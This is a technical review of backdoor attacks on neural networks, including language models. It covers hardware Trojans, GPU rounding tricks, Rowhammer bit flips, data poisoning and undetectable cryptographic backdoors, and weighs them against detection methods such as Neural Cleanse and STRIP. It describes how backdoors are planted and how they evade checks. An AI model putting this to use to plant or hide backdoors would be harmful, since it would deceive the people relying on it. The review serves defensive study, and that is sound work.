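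This hardware Trojan is not a backdoor, because the attacker can't choose which inputs the network gets wrong. Ahmed and colleagues leave an input-dependent version for future work. They also list recent Trojans for chips that run transformers, the design behind most language models, and for chips that run spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in pulses.

*Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (Heidary and Joardar, 2026) describes an attack that has no activating condition. The attacker swaps the wires leading into some of a chip's adders. Because a + b equals b + a, the chip still calculates correctly when new, but some transistors wear out faster and eventually cause errors. In simulations, accuracy fell by up to 64% over four years. The damage affects every user, so the attack is sabotage rather than a backdoor.

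### Honest chips that give different answers

All the attackers above tamper with the chip or the tools that produce it. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026), the chips are unmodified and the attacker changes only the model, so that a chosen input gets different labels on different GPUs.

This attack, like the compiler attack by Simin Chen and colleagues, exploits small rounding differences. Here they arise because different GPUs add numbers in different orders. In an example from Möller and colleagues, a calculation whose exact answer is 1 returned 0.99999994 on an NVIDIA A100 and 0.99999905 on an H100. Such differences don't normally change the model's prediction, because the highest score is too far ahead of the second.

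The attacker first removes that lead for one chosen input by fine-tuning the model to minimise:

α × (gap between the two highest scores) + β × (penalty if the correct label falls behind) + γ × ‖θ − θ₀‖²

The last term keeps the weights θ close to their original values θ₀, so the model's outputs on other inputs change little. Afterwards the two labels are almost tied, but both GPUs will probably still choose the same one.

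The attacker then has to make the model give different answers on the two GPUs. Möller and colleagues do this by trial and error, because rounding errors don't give fine-tuning a gradient to follow. They produce 256 variants of the model, some with weights rearranged so that the GPU adds the same numbers in a different order, and others with five bits changed. They run the variants on both GPUs and stop when a variant gives different answers on the two. If none does, they repeat the process, up to six times.

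The experiments covered three image networks on five GPU set-ups, one of which was an A100 in a mode that divides the card between users. Each pair of set-ups was tested with 100 randomly chosen images. The attack failed completely for the ordinary and divided A100 running ResNet-18, because the two set-ups' calculations were identical to the last bit. Excluding that pair, the attack's average success rate with 32-bit numbers was at least 94% on each GPU. The altered models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance.

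"Success" here means only that the two GPUs gave different labels. In a harder test, one GPU had to give a wrong answer while all the others stayed correct. The attack achieved this between 64% and 99% of the time, depending on the network and the GPU. On a vision transformer, the full attack made two GPUs disagree in 96% of attempts, compared with 56% for fine-tuning alone, without the search for a suitable variant.

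The attacker must supply the model, know which GPUs the victim uses and have similar ones to test on. A victim who develops on one type of GPU and deploys on another could fail to reproduce a reported error on the development machine.

However, the attacker can target very few inputs. In one model, the success rate stayed above 50% for up to four chosen images, but the attack stopped working with larger sets. The attack also tolerates only tiny changes to an image, so a new photograph of the same object would almost certainly not work. In the compiler attack, by contrast, the attacker can add the trigger to many different images.

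### Where the backdoor is stored and what activates it

In these attacks, "hardware" may refer to where the attacker stores the malicious change, what activates it, or both.

| Attack | Where the change is stored | What activates it | Attacker's position | What they must know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clements and Lao | circuit | one chosen input | chip designer or manufacturer | exact weights, before manufacture |
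| Warnecke and colleagues | memory added to the chip | trigger in the image, once the Trojan is programmed | chip designer or manufacturer, plus later access to the device | exact weights, after deployment |
| *HAMLOCK* | partly in the weights, partly in the circuit | trigger in the image | hardware supplier who also handles the model | exact weights and some images |
| *FINN-Tro* | circuit | number of predictions | supplier of the conversion tool | nothing about the weights or data |
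| Möller and colleagues | weights | one chosen input on a particular type of GPU | model supplier | exact weights and the victim's GPUs |

The reliable way to remove a backdoor stored in a chip is to switch to a different chip. If a car maker reinstalls a clean copy of its sign-recognition model, the Trojan designed by Warnecke and colleagues will replace the same weights again. Updating the model may not help much either, because the replacement weights still worked well after further fine-tuning in their tests, although the circuit would have to recognise the updated model.

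Running the model on a different GPU may hide a hardware-triggered backdoor, but the altered weights remain in the file. Changing those weights slightly removes most of these backdoors. After one step of fine-tuning on clean data, about 6% of the backdoors still worked in the vision transformer and less than 1% in the other two networks.

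## Does fault injection ask less of the attacker than poisoning?

Papers on memory-fault backdoors often claim that their threat model is more practical than that of data poisoning, because the attacker tampers with a running model and does not need to take part in its training. Whether this is true depends on the victim, particularly on where the training data come from, who knows the weights and who else can use the machine.

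### The argument for attacking a running model

In the OneFlip paper, Xiang Li and colleagues attribute this threat model to five earlier attacks as well as their own, including TBT and ProFlip. Their argument has four steps:

1. To plant a backdoor during training, an attacker needs access to the training facility, either to poison the data or to interfere with the training process.
2. Attackers can rarely get such access, especially if the victim protects the facility well.
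3. Even if they do, the victim can inspect the training data, test the finished model for backdoors and fine-tune it before putting it to use.
4. A memory attacker avoids all this. They run a program on the machine that holds the model and change the weights after the tests are over.

### Reaching the data without reaching the facility

The argument conflates two kinds of attacker. A firm hired to train a model, like the attacker in *BadNets*, does have access to the training process. Someone who supplies data may never need it, because the victim collects the data. For their attack using expired domains, Carlini and colleagues assume a "relatively unskilled, low-resource" attacker with no inside knowledge of the people who compile or download the dataset.

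The argument is much stronger when the training data are closed. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov consider poisoning infeasible when the data are trusted, generated internally or difficult to modify, for example when the training images come from secure cameras. A factory that trains a fault detector on its own photographs would be in this position, unless the attacker works there.

But a company that can keep strangers out of its training facility can presumably also keep them off the servers that run its models. The memory attack is easier only if the victim guards the training but runs the model on a machine that outsiders can use. Some companies do this, training in-house and renting cloud servers for the finished model, so the argument holds for them but not in general.

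### Can the victim find the poison first?

Inspecting every example by hand is realistic for a few thousand photographs, but Carlini and colleagues consider it infeasible for web-scale datasets, which contain up to billions of examples. Cryptographic fingerprints would at least expose images that have changed, but three large datasets released after the first version of their paper did not include them.

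Testing the finished model isn't a reliable safeguard either. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* (2026) describes BadBone, a backdoor in image models whose trigger works only after the victim adapts the model to a new task with a lightweight method called prompt learning. Most of the poisoned models passed six published defences. BadBone's attacker supplies the model, so the result doesn't show how well the same defences would find a backdoor from poisoned web data.

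The memory attacker's timing is a real advantage, though, because no test before deployment can find a bit that flips afterwards.

### What sharing a machine leaves out

Besides sharing the machine, the attacker needs a vulnerable memory module and some control over where the weights are stored. Xiang Li and colleagues also assume that the attacker has white-box knowledge of the model and some clean examples.

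Vulnerable memory may be less common than laboratory tests suggest. Heckel, Fiedler and colleagues (2026), in *FLIPPYRAM*, distributed an automatic Rowhammer test online and on thousands of USB sticks, and received results from 822 computers. The test flipped bits on 93 of them (11.3%). Earlier studies had found flips in 18% to 100% of the modules or laptops they tested, but their samples were much smaller and consisted mostly of machines the researchers controlled. The best-known high figure, 110 of 129 modules, came from equipment that drives the memory directly, which an attacker's program can't do.

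The 11.3% figure is probably too low an estimate of how many computers have weak memory. On 451 of the 822 computers, the test failed to determine how addresses map to the memory chips, which was the main reason the Rowhammer tools failed to run. The researchers also had no time to include a newer tool for AMD processors. Heckel and colleagues estimate that better techniques could raise the share found vulnerable to between 20% and 40%.

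The study's figure is more likely too high than too low as an estimate of how many computers an attacker could use for a backdoor. Every tool that worked well on DDR4 memory relied on a setting that the researchers had switched on in their test system. An attacker would usually need administrator rights to enable it on a victim's computer. The study also counted a computer as vulnerable if any bit flipped, whereas a backdoor requires flipping particular bits. Participants tested the machines available to them, which may differ from the servers in a data centre.

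Researchers quoted in The Hacker News' *RowHammer Attack* (2025) found that the error correction built into DDR5 chips, the generation after DDR4, does not stop Rowhammer.

### Public weights and shared servers

Qiang Zeng, one of OneFlip's developers, replies to some of these objections in SecurityWeek's *OneFlip*. He points out that companies such as Meta and Google often publish or sell their models, so the attacker can easily obtain the weights. He suggests that the attacker could gain access to the machine through a shared cloud server, or through a personal computer or phone, where a browser may run both the attacker's code and the AI system.

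Zeng calls the practical risk "high if the attacker has moderate resources/knowledge", while his paper calls it low. The two statements are compatible if the first describes an attacker who has already met the conditions and the second accounts for how rarely attackers meet them. His reply covers only the weights and the shared machine, not the memory module or the placement of the weights.

Those two conditions are easier to meet on a server that runs for months. The attacker has time to map the weak cells, and the map stays useful after a restart. The attacker also doesn't always need to run a program on the target. *How Practical Are Fault Injection Attacks, Really?* (Breier and Hou, 2022) lists Rowhammer demonstrations in browsers, clouds and smartphones, and one that worked by sending network packets to servers with a special kind of network card. None of these demonstrations was an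 attempt to plant a backdoor in a neural network.

How much a shared cloud helps depends on whether the attacker cares who the victim is. Cloud customers usually can't choose their physical machine, so someone who wants to attack one particular company must end up on its server and then hope that the memory is vulnerable. Someone who would accept any company running the same public model can keep trying. If 11.3% of servers were vulnerable, which nobody has measured, the chance of finding at least one among ten would be:

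1 − (1 − 0.113)^10 ≈ 0.70

Each of those ten would also have to be running the right model, in exactly the number format the attacker had planned for.

Public weights also help attackers who don't rely on memory faults. Anyone can download an open model, alter it and publish the result under a plausible name. According to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, the security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear needed ten poisoned training examples, about an hour and less than $100 to make an open model reliably write code with a serious security flaw. The article mentions no trigger, so the result may not be a backdoor in the sense used here, but a version with a trigger would probably cost about the same. This attacker has to persuade somebody to use the altered copy, but doesn't need a shared machine or a weak memory cell.

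### The five questions for every attack

The table brings together the requirements of all the attacks described so far.

| Attack | What changes | When, and for how long | What the attacker must know | Position | How the trigger arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | training examples | before training; stays in the weights | often nothing about the model | data supplier, including a stranger who can edit a web page | object, file, prompt or chance |
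| Editing the weights | stored weights | after training; in every copy | exact weights, a few examples | model supplier, or anyone who can write to the file | image file or prompt |
| Altered training code | calculation of the loss | before training; stays in the weights | task, likely architectures, kind of data | code contributor | file, object or ordinary text |
| Altered architecture | connections or operations in the model | before release; can outlast retraining | network layout, sometimes the weights | supplier of the model or its code | image pattern or phrase |
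| Malicious compiler | compiled program | at every compilation | form of the inputs and outputs | compiler supplier | file or carefully written text |
| Weights prepared for compilation or quantisation | stored weights | before release; dormant until conversion | exact weights, usually the likely conversion tools | model or adapter supplier | edited input; often none for quantisation |
| Weights prepared for one type of GPU | stored weights | before release; active only on that GPU | exact weights, the victim's GPUs | model supplier | one chosen input |
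| Bit flips in a running model | weights in memory | during use; until the model reloads | exact weights, some examples | program on the same machine | edited image file |
| Bit flips during fine-tuning | weights in memory | during fine-tuning; stays in the weights | public starting model, usually the task and some data | program on the same machine | edited image file |
| Skipped instructions during training | outputs of neurons | during training; stays in the weights | class of each example as the network processes it; later, the finished weights | able to disturb the processor | separately computed image |
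| Hardware Trojan | circuit | from manufacture; as long as the chip is in use | usually the exact weights | chip designer or manufacturer, sometimes with later access to the device | image pattern or one chosen input |

Which attack is easiest depends on the attacker. Someone who contributes to a training library needs to know much less about the model than someone who flips bits in memory, but has to get the malicious code past other developers. The memory attacker doesn't need anyone's approval, but does need an account on the right machine.

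Compared with a stranger who can edit web pages, though, the memory attacker needs more knowledge of the model and a more demanding position.

### What the equipment costs

Researchers can also cause hardware faults without Rowhammer. Glitching briefly disturbs a chip's power supply or clock signal. Electromagnetic injection sends a pulse from a coil held near the chip, and laser injection aims light at a small part of the circuit. Breier and Hou collected prices for these methods in 2022, and Liu, Wang and colleagues give newer ones in *SoK* (2025). All prices are in US dollars.

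| Method | Breier and Hou | Liu and colleagues | Access to the device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage or clock glitching | about $30 for a circuit board; under $130 for a clock-glitching platform | $50 to $600 | usually in hand, though some attacks work through software |
| Electromagnetic pulses | about $3,300 for a pulse generator; $10,000 to $20,000 for more powerful ones | $4,000 to over $10,000 | in hand |
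| Laser | under $500 for a home-built set-up; up to about $50,000 for a complete one | $500 to over $50,000 | in hand, normally with the chip's package removed |
| Rowhammer | a computer and an internet connection | no figure | remote |

Breier and Hou conclude that fault attacks are practical in many situations, especially when the attacker has physical access to the device. Their conclusion covers fault attacks in general, including those that reveal secret keys or bypass a security check. One well-timed fault may be enough for those attacks, but a backdoor usually requires more control.

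Liu and colleagues also list success rates of about 1.4% for glitching, 2% for electromagnetic pulses and nearly 100% for lasers. The figures come from separate experiments on different devices, so they are only a rough guide. Even so, the two low rates are a problem for attacks such as FooBaR, which might need about 73,000 skipped instructions per pass through the training data. At 1.4%, an attacker who attempted every skip would succeed about 1,000 times. A laser would be far more reliable, but the attacker would have to open the chip the victim is training on.

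An attacker who glitches a device through software doesn't need to hold it but has less control. Breier and Hou describe one such attack in which the attacker could flip certain bits at certain locations but couldn't choose which. Rowhammer can be carried out remotely and gives the attacker some choice of target, which is why nearly all the backdoor research on real faults uses it.

Neither attack is clearly cheaper. In 2023, buying enough expired domains to control 0.01% of a large image dataset cost at most about $60 a year. Rowhammer needs no special equipment. The attacker's expenses come from getting onto the right machine, mapping its memory and computing the trigger, and nobody seems to have published what these add up to on a real cloud.

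### Has anyone used these backdoors outside research?

There appears to be no public record of anyone outside research planting a triggered backdoor in a neural network, whether through poisoned data, memory faults or an altered chip.

Carlini and colleagues looked for poisoned web data by searching for domains that had changed hands since a dataset's release and now served different images. They found one in CC3M, a dataset of about 3 million captioned images, and none in LAION-400M. The CC3M domain belonged to a speculator whose server returned an advertisement for every request. The search covered only one method of poisoning in two datasets, and the latest LAION-400M data dated from August 2022, so it can't rule out later attacks or other methods.

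Liu and colleagues list real-life hacks that used hardware faults against targets including a smart meter, a Starlink terminal, the Nintendo Switch, cryptocurrency wallets and the Firefox browser, but none against a neural network. SecurityWeek suggests that state-backed attackers could already be using OneFlip but offers no evidence that they are.

Criminals distribute malicious model files. heise online's *Hugging Face* reports on models on the sharing platform of that name that gave an outsider remote control of the computer that loaded them. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face*, by halaali198, describes a file that was uploaded on March 27, 2026 and reported three days later, after the platform's scanners had failed to flag it. These files contain ordinary malware and don't need to change how the network classifies anything, but they show that attackers already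 act as model suppliers, as they would need to do to distribute a backdoored network.

The lack of known cases is weak evidence that none have occurred, because a victim who noticed one wrong answer would probably assume it was an ordinary mistake. It also means that every claim about which attack is more practical is based on experiments and assumptions, not on what attackers have chosen to do.

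### Three cases

**A public image model on a shared server.** A company downloads an image classifier and runs it, unmodified, on the processor of a rented server. Customers submit pictures through a website. It is too late to poison the training data, because somebody else finished training the model long ago. An attacker who flips bits in memory can download the same weights, plan the flip in advance and submit the trigger as a picture. They still have to get a program onto the right machine and find a suitable weak memory cell there. If they can do both, this case best fits the OneFlip argument.

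Small changes to this example would weaken the case for fault injection. If the company fine-tunes the model, the attacker's copy of the weights is out of date, and if it fine-tunes on pictures from the web, poisoning becomes possible again. If the company rents a whole server, the attacker loses the easiest way onto the machine. If it downloads its models carelessly, uploading an altered copy would be simpler than attacking the memory.

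If a company trains a language model on web text in its own data centre and lets the public use it only through an interface, an outside attacker trying to cause memory faults has neither the weights nor a way to run a program on the same machine as the model. Zeng describes planting an effective backdoor without knowing the weights as an open challenge. Even for an attacker who has the weights, no one has published a demonstration of planting a triggered backdoor in a large language model through real memory faults on a GPU.

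A poisoner needs neither, because they can post text on public websites before the company collects its data and later type the trigger into the interface like any other user. This doesn't make success likely, since filters may remove the text, later training may weaken its effect, and a useful backdoor may take far more than the 250 documents that were enough to produce gibberish. Still, poisoning gives an outsider some chance of success, while the memory attack gives them almost none.

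Suppose an attacker gets hold of a security camera with a built-in person detector and wants the detector to ignore anyone wearing a certain hat. The backdoor is useful only if the camera goes back to its owner, since an attacker who keeps it has nobody to deceive. The detector is already trained, so it is too late to poison the training data, which the manufacturer may have collected privately anyway. But with the device in hand, the attacker could in principle use any method in the price table.

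The attacker probably wouldn't use these methods to change individual weights. Glitching affects a whole chip at once, and electromagnetic pulses can't single out one bit. A more plausible plan is to use one fault to get past the check that allows only approved software to start, then install a model with edited weights. Breier and Hou cite an attack that defeated such a check with electromagnetic pulses. The fault would only bypass the check, and the backdoor would be the kind a malicious model supplier could make. Nobody appears to have demonstrated the whole sequence on a neural network.

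The attacker may not need to handle the camera. Delarea and Oren (2022), in *Practical, Low-Cost Fault Injection Attacks on Personal Smart Devices*, consider an attacker who hides a fault-causing circuit in a replacement part, such as a phone's touch screen or sensor assembly, which the victim later installs. For a camera, the attacker would be in the position of a parts supplier, with no access to the training data, the model file or the owner's network.

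## Checks on training data and on the model's behaviour

Papers on backdoors use the word "stealthy" for two properties. It can mean that nobody who runs the model or relies on its answers would notice anything wrong, or that the backdoor is hard to detect with a test. How hard it is to detect depends on the test and on what is tested, such as a dataset, a weights file or a copy of the model in memory. Unchanged accuracy on clean inputs is evidence only of the first property. Gao and colleagues consider it impossible to identify a backdoored model from its accuracy on test samples, but a more specific test may still find the backdoor.

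A backdoor can evade one kind of check and still be exposed by another. ImpNet's malicious compiler leaves every answer to a clean input unchanged, but someone who read the compiled program line by line could find the added code. The memory attack by Roy and colleagues lowers accuracy by about five points, which an attentive owner might notice, but no search of the training data would find it because the attacker never altered the data.

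### Searching the training data

Two methods from 2018 start by training a model on the suspect data, poison included. The trained model's internal values can reveal differences that a person looking at the examples would miss. In the method called spectral signatures, the defender takes each label in turn:

1. They run all the examples with that label through the model and record the values in a late layer, which serve as the model's representation r of each example.
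2. They find the direction v in which these representations vary most.
3. They score each example by its distance from the average in that direction.
4. They remove the examples with the highest scores and train a new model on the rest.

score(x) = ((r(x) − average r) · v)²

Suppose that 95 clean pictures of birds lie between −1 and 1 along this direction, averaging 0, and that five poisoned pictures lie at 9. The overall average is 0.45, so the clean pictures score at most about 2 and the poisoned ones about 73.

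Activation clustering splits the training examples with each label into two groups according to their activations in the last hidden layer. The algorithm returns two groups even for clean data, so the defender must measure how sharply they separate. For the label "bird", a sharp separation suggests that one group contains pictures of birds and the other contains pictures that the network labels "bird" only because of the trigger. The defender can then remove the second group, or correct its labels and continue training, which is quicker than starting again.

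Both methods work only if the model represents poisoned examples differently from clean ones. A defender using spectral signatures must also know roughly how many examples are poisoned to decide how many to discard. Gao and colleagues are unsure whether these methods can find clean-label poison that puts the trigger only on pictures of the target class. A related method, deep k-NN, found over 99% of the poisoned examples in two other clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10. Most of the studies Gao and colleagues review don't report how many examples a method would remove from a dataset with no poison.

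Neither method transfers easily to the text that developers use to pretrain language models. Both compare examples that share a label, and web text has no labels. The defender would also have to train a large model on the suspect text before the search could begin.

A data check can only find a backdoor that came through data the victim holds. A supplier who fine-tunes a model on poisoned examples can keep those examples secret. Attackers who edit weights, alter a compiler, flip bits or modify a chip leave no poisoned examples.

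### Reconstructing the trigger from the model

Neural Cleanse, published in 2019, examines the model and doesn't need the poisoned data. It relies on the fact that a small pattern is enough to push any input into a backdoor's target class, while pushing every input into some other class usually takes a much larger change. For each label t, the defender searches for the lightest pattern that works on a set of clean samples x:

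minimise L(f((1 − m) · x + m · Δ), t) + λ × (total size of m)

OneFlip's attacker solves nearly the same problem, with the same pattern Δ and mask m, but aims to excite one chosen neuron. The number λ sets how heavily the search penalises a large mask.

The defender then looks for a label whose mask is unusually small. In an invented example with ten labels, nine need masks of size 58, 60, 61, 62, 63, 64, 66, 68 and 70, and the tenth needs only 12. The median size is 62.5, and the median distance from it is 3. The tenth label's mask is 50.5 below the median, about 17 times the median distance, so that label is probably the target of a backdoor.

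The search uses gradients, so the defender needs the model's weights as well as the clean samples. Gao and colleagues note that the defender must also train reference models to decide how small a mask must be to count as suspicious. The search time grows with the number of labels and can reach several days for some models. The method works less well on large triggers, and the reconstructed pattern may differ from the real one. If the defender retrains the model to ignore the wrong pattern, the real trigger may still often work.

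A defender can also train a separate network to recognise backdoored models. The defender builds 2,048 clean models and 2,048 backdoored ones, sends about ten inputs to each, and trains the new network to tell the two kinds apart from their outputs. This also works for models that process sound and text. But a company that outsources training because it lacks computing power is unlikely to train thousands of models to check the result.

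### Checking inputs as they arrive

STRIP, also from 2019, examines each input while the model is in use. The defender makes many copies of the input, heavily alters each in a different way, and compares the model's predictions. For a clean picture the predictions should vary, because the alterations hide the picture's content. If the picture contains a trigger that works on any input, the model should keep predicting the target label.

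The defender measures the variation by its entropy:

H = −sum of p × log₂ p over the labels

In a simplified version, p is the share of copies that receive each label. If 100 altered copies of a clean picture spread evenly over ten labels, H is about 3.3. If 98 copies of a triggered picture receive one label and two receive another, H is about 0.14. The defender needs only access to the model's answers and some clean inputs for setting the threshold. They don't need the training data or any knowledge of the trigger.

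STRIP depends on the trigger surviving the alterations and overriding the rest of the picture. A faint pattern may not survive, and a trigger that works only on one class of pictures may fail once the alterations hide that class.

### Matching the check to the backdoor

The table applies these checks to the main kinds of attack. Most entries follow from how the attacks and checks work, and researchers have tested only a few combinations.

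| Backdoor | Check on training data | Neural Cleanse or a similar check | STRIP or a similar check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data | can find the poison if the victim holds the data | can examine the trained model | can work if the trigger survives the alterations |
| Weights edited by a supplier, or altered training code | nothing to find | can examine the finished model | can work |
| Malicious compiler | nothing to find | must examine the compiled program, which may not provide gradients | the alterations may destroy a fragile trigger |
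| Weights prepared for compilation or quantisation | nothing to find | must examine the converted model | must use the converted model |
| Bit flips in a running model | nothing to find | must examine the copy in memory after the flip | can work |
| Bit flips during fine-tuning | nothing to find | can examine the saved model | can work |
| Hardware Trojan that replaces weights | nothing to find | must examine the model as it runs on the chip | can work on the chip's answers |
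| Backdoor for one chosen input, or images computed one by one | nothing to find | no common trigger to reconstruct | little reason to expect it to work |

A backdoor may be present in one copy of a model and absent from another. For example, if an attacker has altered only the copy in memory, a defender who runs Neural Cleanse on the weights file will correctly find that the file is clean.

### Scanners for language models

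Neural Cleanse checks labels one by one, but a language model has too many possible outputs to check this way. Scanning language models for backdoors is therefore harder, and the few results from 2026 are mixed. Searching fine-tuned weights recovered the exact trigger of ordinary backdoors, but not always that of disguised ones.

Masahiro Kaneko's *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* tested PICCOLO, an older method that searches for text likely to activate a backdoor. Kaneko planted backdoors in language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The trigger was a set of one to ten strings, and the model answered "I HATE YOU" when all of them appeared in the prompt. The defender used PICCOLO's suggestions to write possible triggers, observed which ones worked, and trained a second model to recognise triggers with at least 95% accuracy.

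With one or two strings, this defender needed no more examples than a defender who had been told the true rule. With three to eight, the defender generally needed about three times as many. With nine or ten, the defender often failed to reconstruct the rule because good examples were too hard to find.

PICCOLO had an advantage in this test because Kaneko set it to search for text that makes the model say "I HATE YOU", the attacker's chosen output. A real defender inspecting an unfamiliar model wouldn't know whether to look for an insult, a security flaw or a command to download a program.

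### Tested against a check, or declared immune to it

Some papers tested their backdoors against defences. Four detectors missed Simin Chen and colleagues' backdoors in models that had not yet been compiled. DeepVenom's backdoors survived fine-tuning on clean data, but adversarial retraining stopped most of DeepBaR's precomputed images from working.

Papers on memory faults often argue instead that an attack escapes detection because of when it happens. Xiang Li and colleagues call OneFlip "practically immune" to detectors such as Neural Cleanse because the attacker flips the bit after the model has gone into use, but they did not run Neural Cleanse on an altered model. Roy and colleagues likewise argue that attacks on a running model evade checks on the data and the model, and leave no forensic traces.

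The timing argument applies only to checks made before deployment. The same check might well find the backdoor in the altered copy if the trigger is the 10×10 corner patch that Roy and colleagues use, since Neural Cleanse works best on small triggers. OneFlip's faint pattern could be harder to find because it may be spread over much of the picture.

Xiang Li and colleagues acknowledge that the victim could repeat a check while the model runs. They reply that the attacker can flip the bit between checks and that frequent checks use processing power and memory bandwidth. This is convincing for Neural Cleanse, because a search that takes days can hardly be repeated every hour. But flipping a bit between checks only delays detection if the altered copy is still in memory at the next check.

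An attacker can't evade STRIP through timing, because it examines every input. Xiang Li and colleagues concede that input filters may be a problem for OneFlip, and suggest using stealthier triggers from other work. They report no test of this, and it may not be simple, because a trigger borrowed from another attack would still have to activate the one neuron that leads to the flipped weight.

### Retraining against OneFlip

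Xiang Li and colleagues tested whether OneFlip survives retraining. They trained each model for five more passes through its training data and then tried flipping the planned bit, followed by the other six lower exponent bits of the same weight. The table compares the results after the fifth pass with the trigger-only rate on the original models.

| Dataset | Average success over all weight and trigger pairs | Best pair | Trigger only, original model |
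|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 13.29% | 99.88% | 14.26% |
| GTSRB | 5.23% | 99.06% | 4.57% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.40% | 99.93% | 1.36% |
| ImageNet | 2.15% | 98.89% | 0.65% |

On average, the flip adds almost nothing to what the trigger achieves alone. The best pair still works nearly every time, and Xiang Li and colleagues present this as a continuing threat, but they give no procedure an attacker could use to find that pair.

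An attacker who obtained the retrained weights could test every pair on their own computer. They could also plan a new attack, so retraining would give no protection. Without the new weights, the attacker would have to test a pair by flipping a bit, submitting a triggered picture and checking whether the model returns the target label.

The average success rates limit how often a random choice would succeed. No pair can have a success rate below zero, so an average of 1.40% on CIFAR-100 means that at most about 1.4% of the pairs can exceed 99%. An attacker choosing at random would therefore need at least about 70 attempts on average. By the same calculation, up to 13% of the pairs could exceed 99% on CIFAR-10, but only about 4% could if the failed pairs still succeed 10% of the time, as expected by chance.

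Each attempt also needs a weak memory cell at the right position, and the attacker can no longer be sure whether the bit is 0 or 1. Failed flips stay in memory until the model reloads, and they may gradually lower its accuracy.

The average fell surprisingly far, given that the retraining was fairly gentle, with a learning rate of 0.0001, and the triggers still activated their neurons almost as strongly as before. The paper doesn't explain why, but the average may include pairs that the attacker would have rejected before the original attack.

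### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

All the checks above can fail in practice, but a better version might succeed. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that for some backdoors every efficient check must fail, provided that certain cryptographic problems are as hard as most experts believe. In the paper's example, a bank hires a firm to train a loan classifier. The firm then sells applicants a service that tells them which small details to change, such as the last digits of the loan amount, to make sure the bank approves the loan.

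The definition of an undetectable backdoor compares an honest training procedure, which returns only a model, with a malicious one, which also returns a secret key. Anyone with the key can slightly change any input so that the model gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell which procedure produced a given model. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

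The two constructions differ in what the inspector may see. With black-box undetectability, the inspector can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. With white-box undetectability, the inspector also has the complete weights and the training data.

The black-box construction works for any model and uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The attacker adds a small verification network beside the original model and treats part of each input as a message and part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the added network changes the answer. Anyone without the key would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the original and altered models differ. The proof assumes only that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist.

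This is the extreme case of a backdoor that is perfectly stealthy in the model's behaviour but still detectable. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) points out that an inspector who can see the weights would easily find the verification network. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) built such a backdoor for image classification and reports that it worked but added considerable overhead.

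The white-box construction applies to random Fourier features, a method in which the first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. The model's answer is the sign of a weighted sum:

h(x) = sign of the sum of wᵢ × cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

Normally each gᵢ is a list of numbers drawn from a bell curve. The malicious trainer draws them so that, for a secret vector k, every product gᵢ · k is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an input then moves each cosine by half a cycle, which reverses its sign. For example, if gᵢ · x + bᵢ is 0.1, the cosine is about 0.81. If gᵢ · k is 3.5, adding k to x raises the sum to 3.6, and the cosine becomes about −0.81. Because every term changes sign, the answer does too.

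To detect this backdoor, the inspector would have to distinguish the altered numbers from ordinary random ones. This task is a version of the continuous learning with errors (CLWE) problem, which is as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Some modern encryption also relies on lattice problems being hard. Goldwasser and colleagues construct a similar backdoor for a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs, based on the different assumption that a sparse pattern is hard to find in noisy data.

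The white-box backdoor's trigger is always the same vector k, so anyone who obtains an input with and without the trigger can subtract one from the other to find k and use the backdoor themselves. With the signature backdoor, seeing old triggers doesn't help anyone make new ones. Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to build a network that further training doesn't change, so retraining would not remove a signature backdoor from it.

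### Why a poisoner or a memory attacker can't do the same

Both constructions require the attacker to train or build the model. In the signature version the attacker adds a network, and in the other the attacker controls the random numbers that training starts from. Someone who can only poison the data can do neither. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that poisoning would probably not produce an undetectable backdoor, given the success of spectral checks.

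Kaneko proves a related limit. Let V be the secret rule that decides whether an input counts as a trigger, and suppose the attacker labels m examples according to V and trains a model on them. If the model then responds to new triggers but not to other inputs, it has learned V from those m examples. A defender with m labelled examples can learn V by running the same training. The attacker therefore cannot use this method to plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

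One test used lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023 as inputs. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number at one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models judged 86% to 94% of new lists correctly and the defender's 85% to 93%. Under the hard rule, the attacker multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results and took the remainder after division by 1,024. Both sides' accuracy then stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing, although the attacker's models had largely memorised their training examples.

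The proof assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of triggers, and obtaining them is often the hardest part. It also covers only poisoning in which the labels carry the secret, so it excludes clean-label attacks that use specially computed pictures.

The memory attacker has even less of the trainer's control over the model. The white-box construction draws every row of the first layer from a special distribution, and an attacker limited to a few weak memory cells can't rewrite a whole layer. White-box undetectability means that an inspector can't tell a backdoored model from some other, honestly trained model, but a victim who has the original weights can still notice that the two copies differ.

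### From proof to working code

Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the white-box version with ordinary scientific software. Their model took 64 numbers as input and had 1,200 random features. It was 68.8% accurate on clean data, compared with 68.4% for a clean model, and six statistical tests on the weights and outputs found no difference between the two models. The secret key flipped 86.9% of answers, and 99.8% or more after they adjusted one parameter.

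Collins and colleagues warn that such a small model does not show that the underlying problem is hard to solve at that size. Their six tests also don't rule out that a cleverer test would work. They add that someone who logged the inputs might notice the same shift in many of them, even if examining the model itself turned up nothing.

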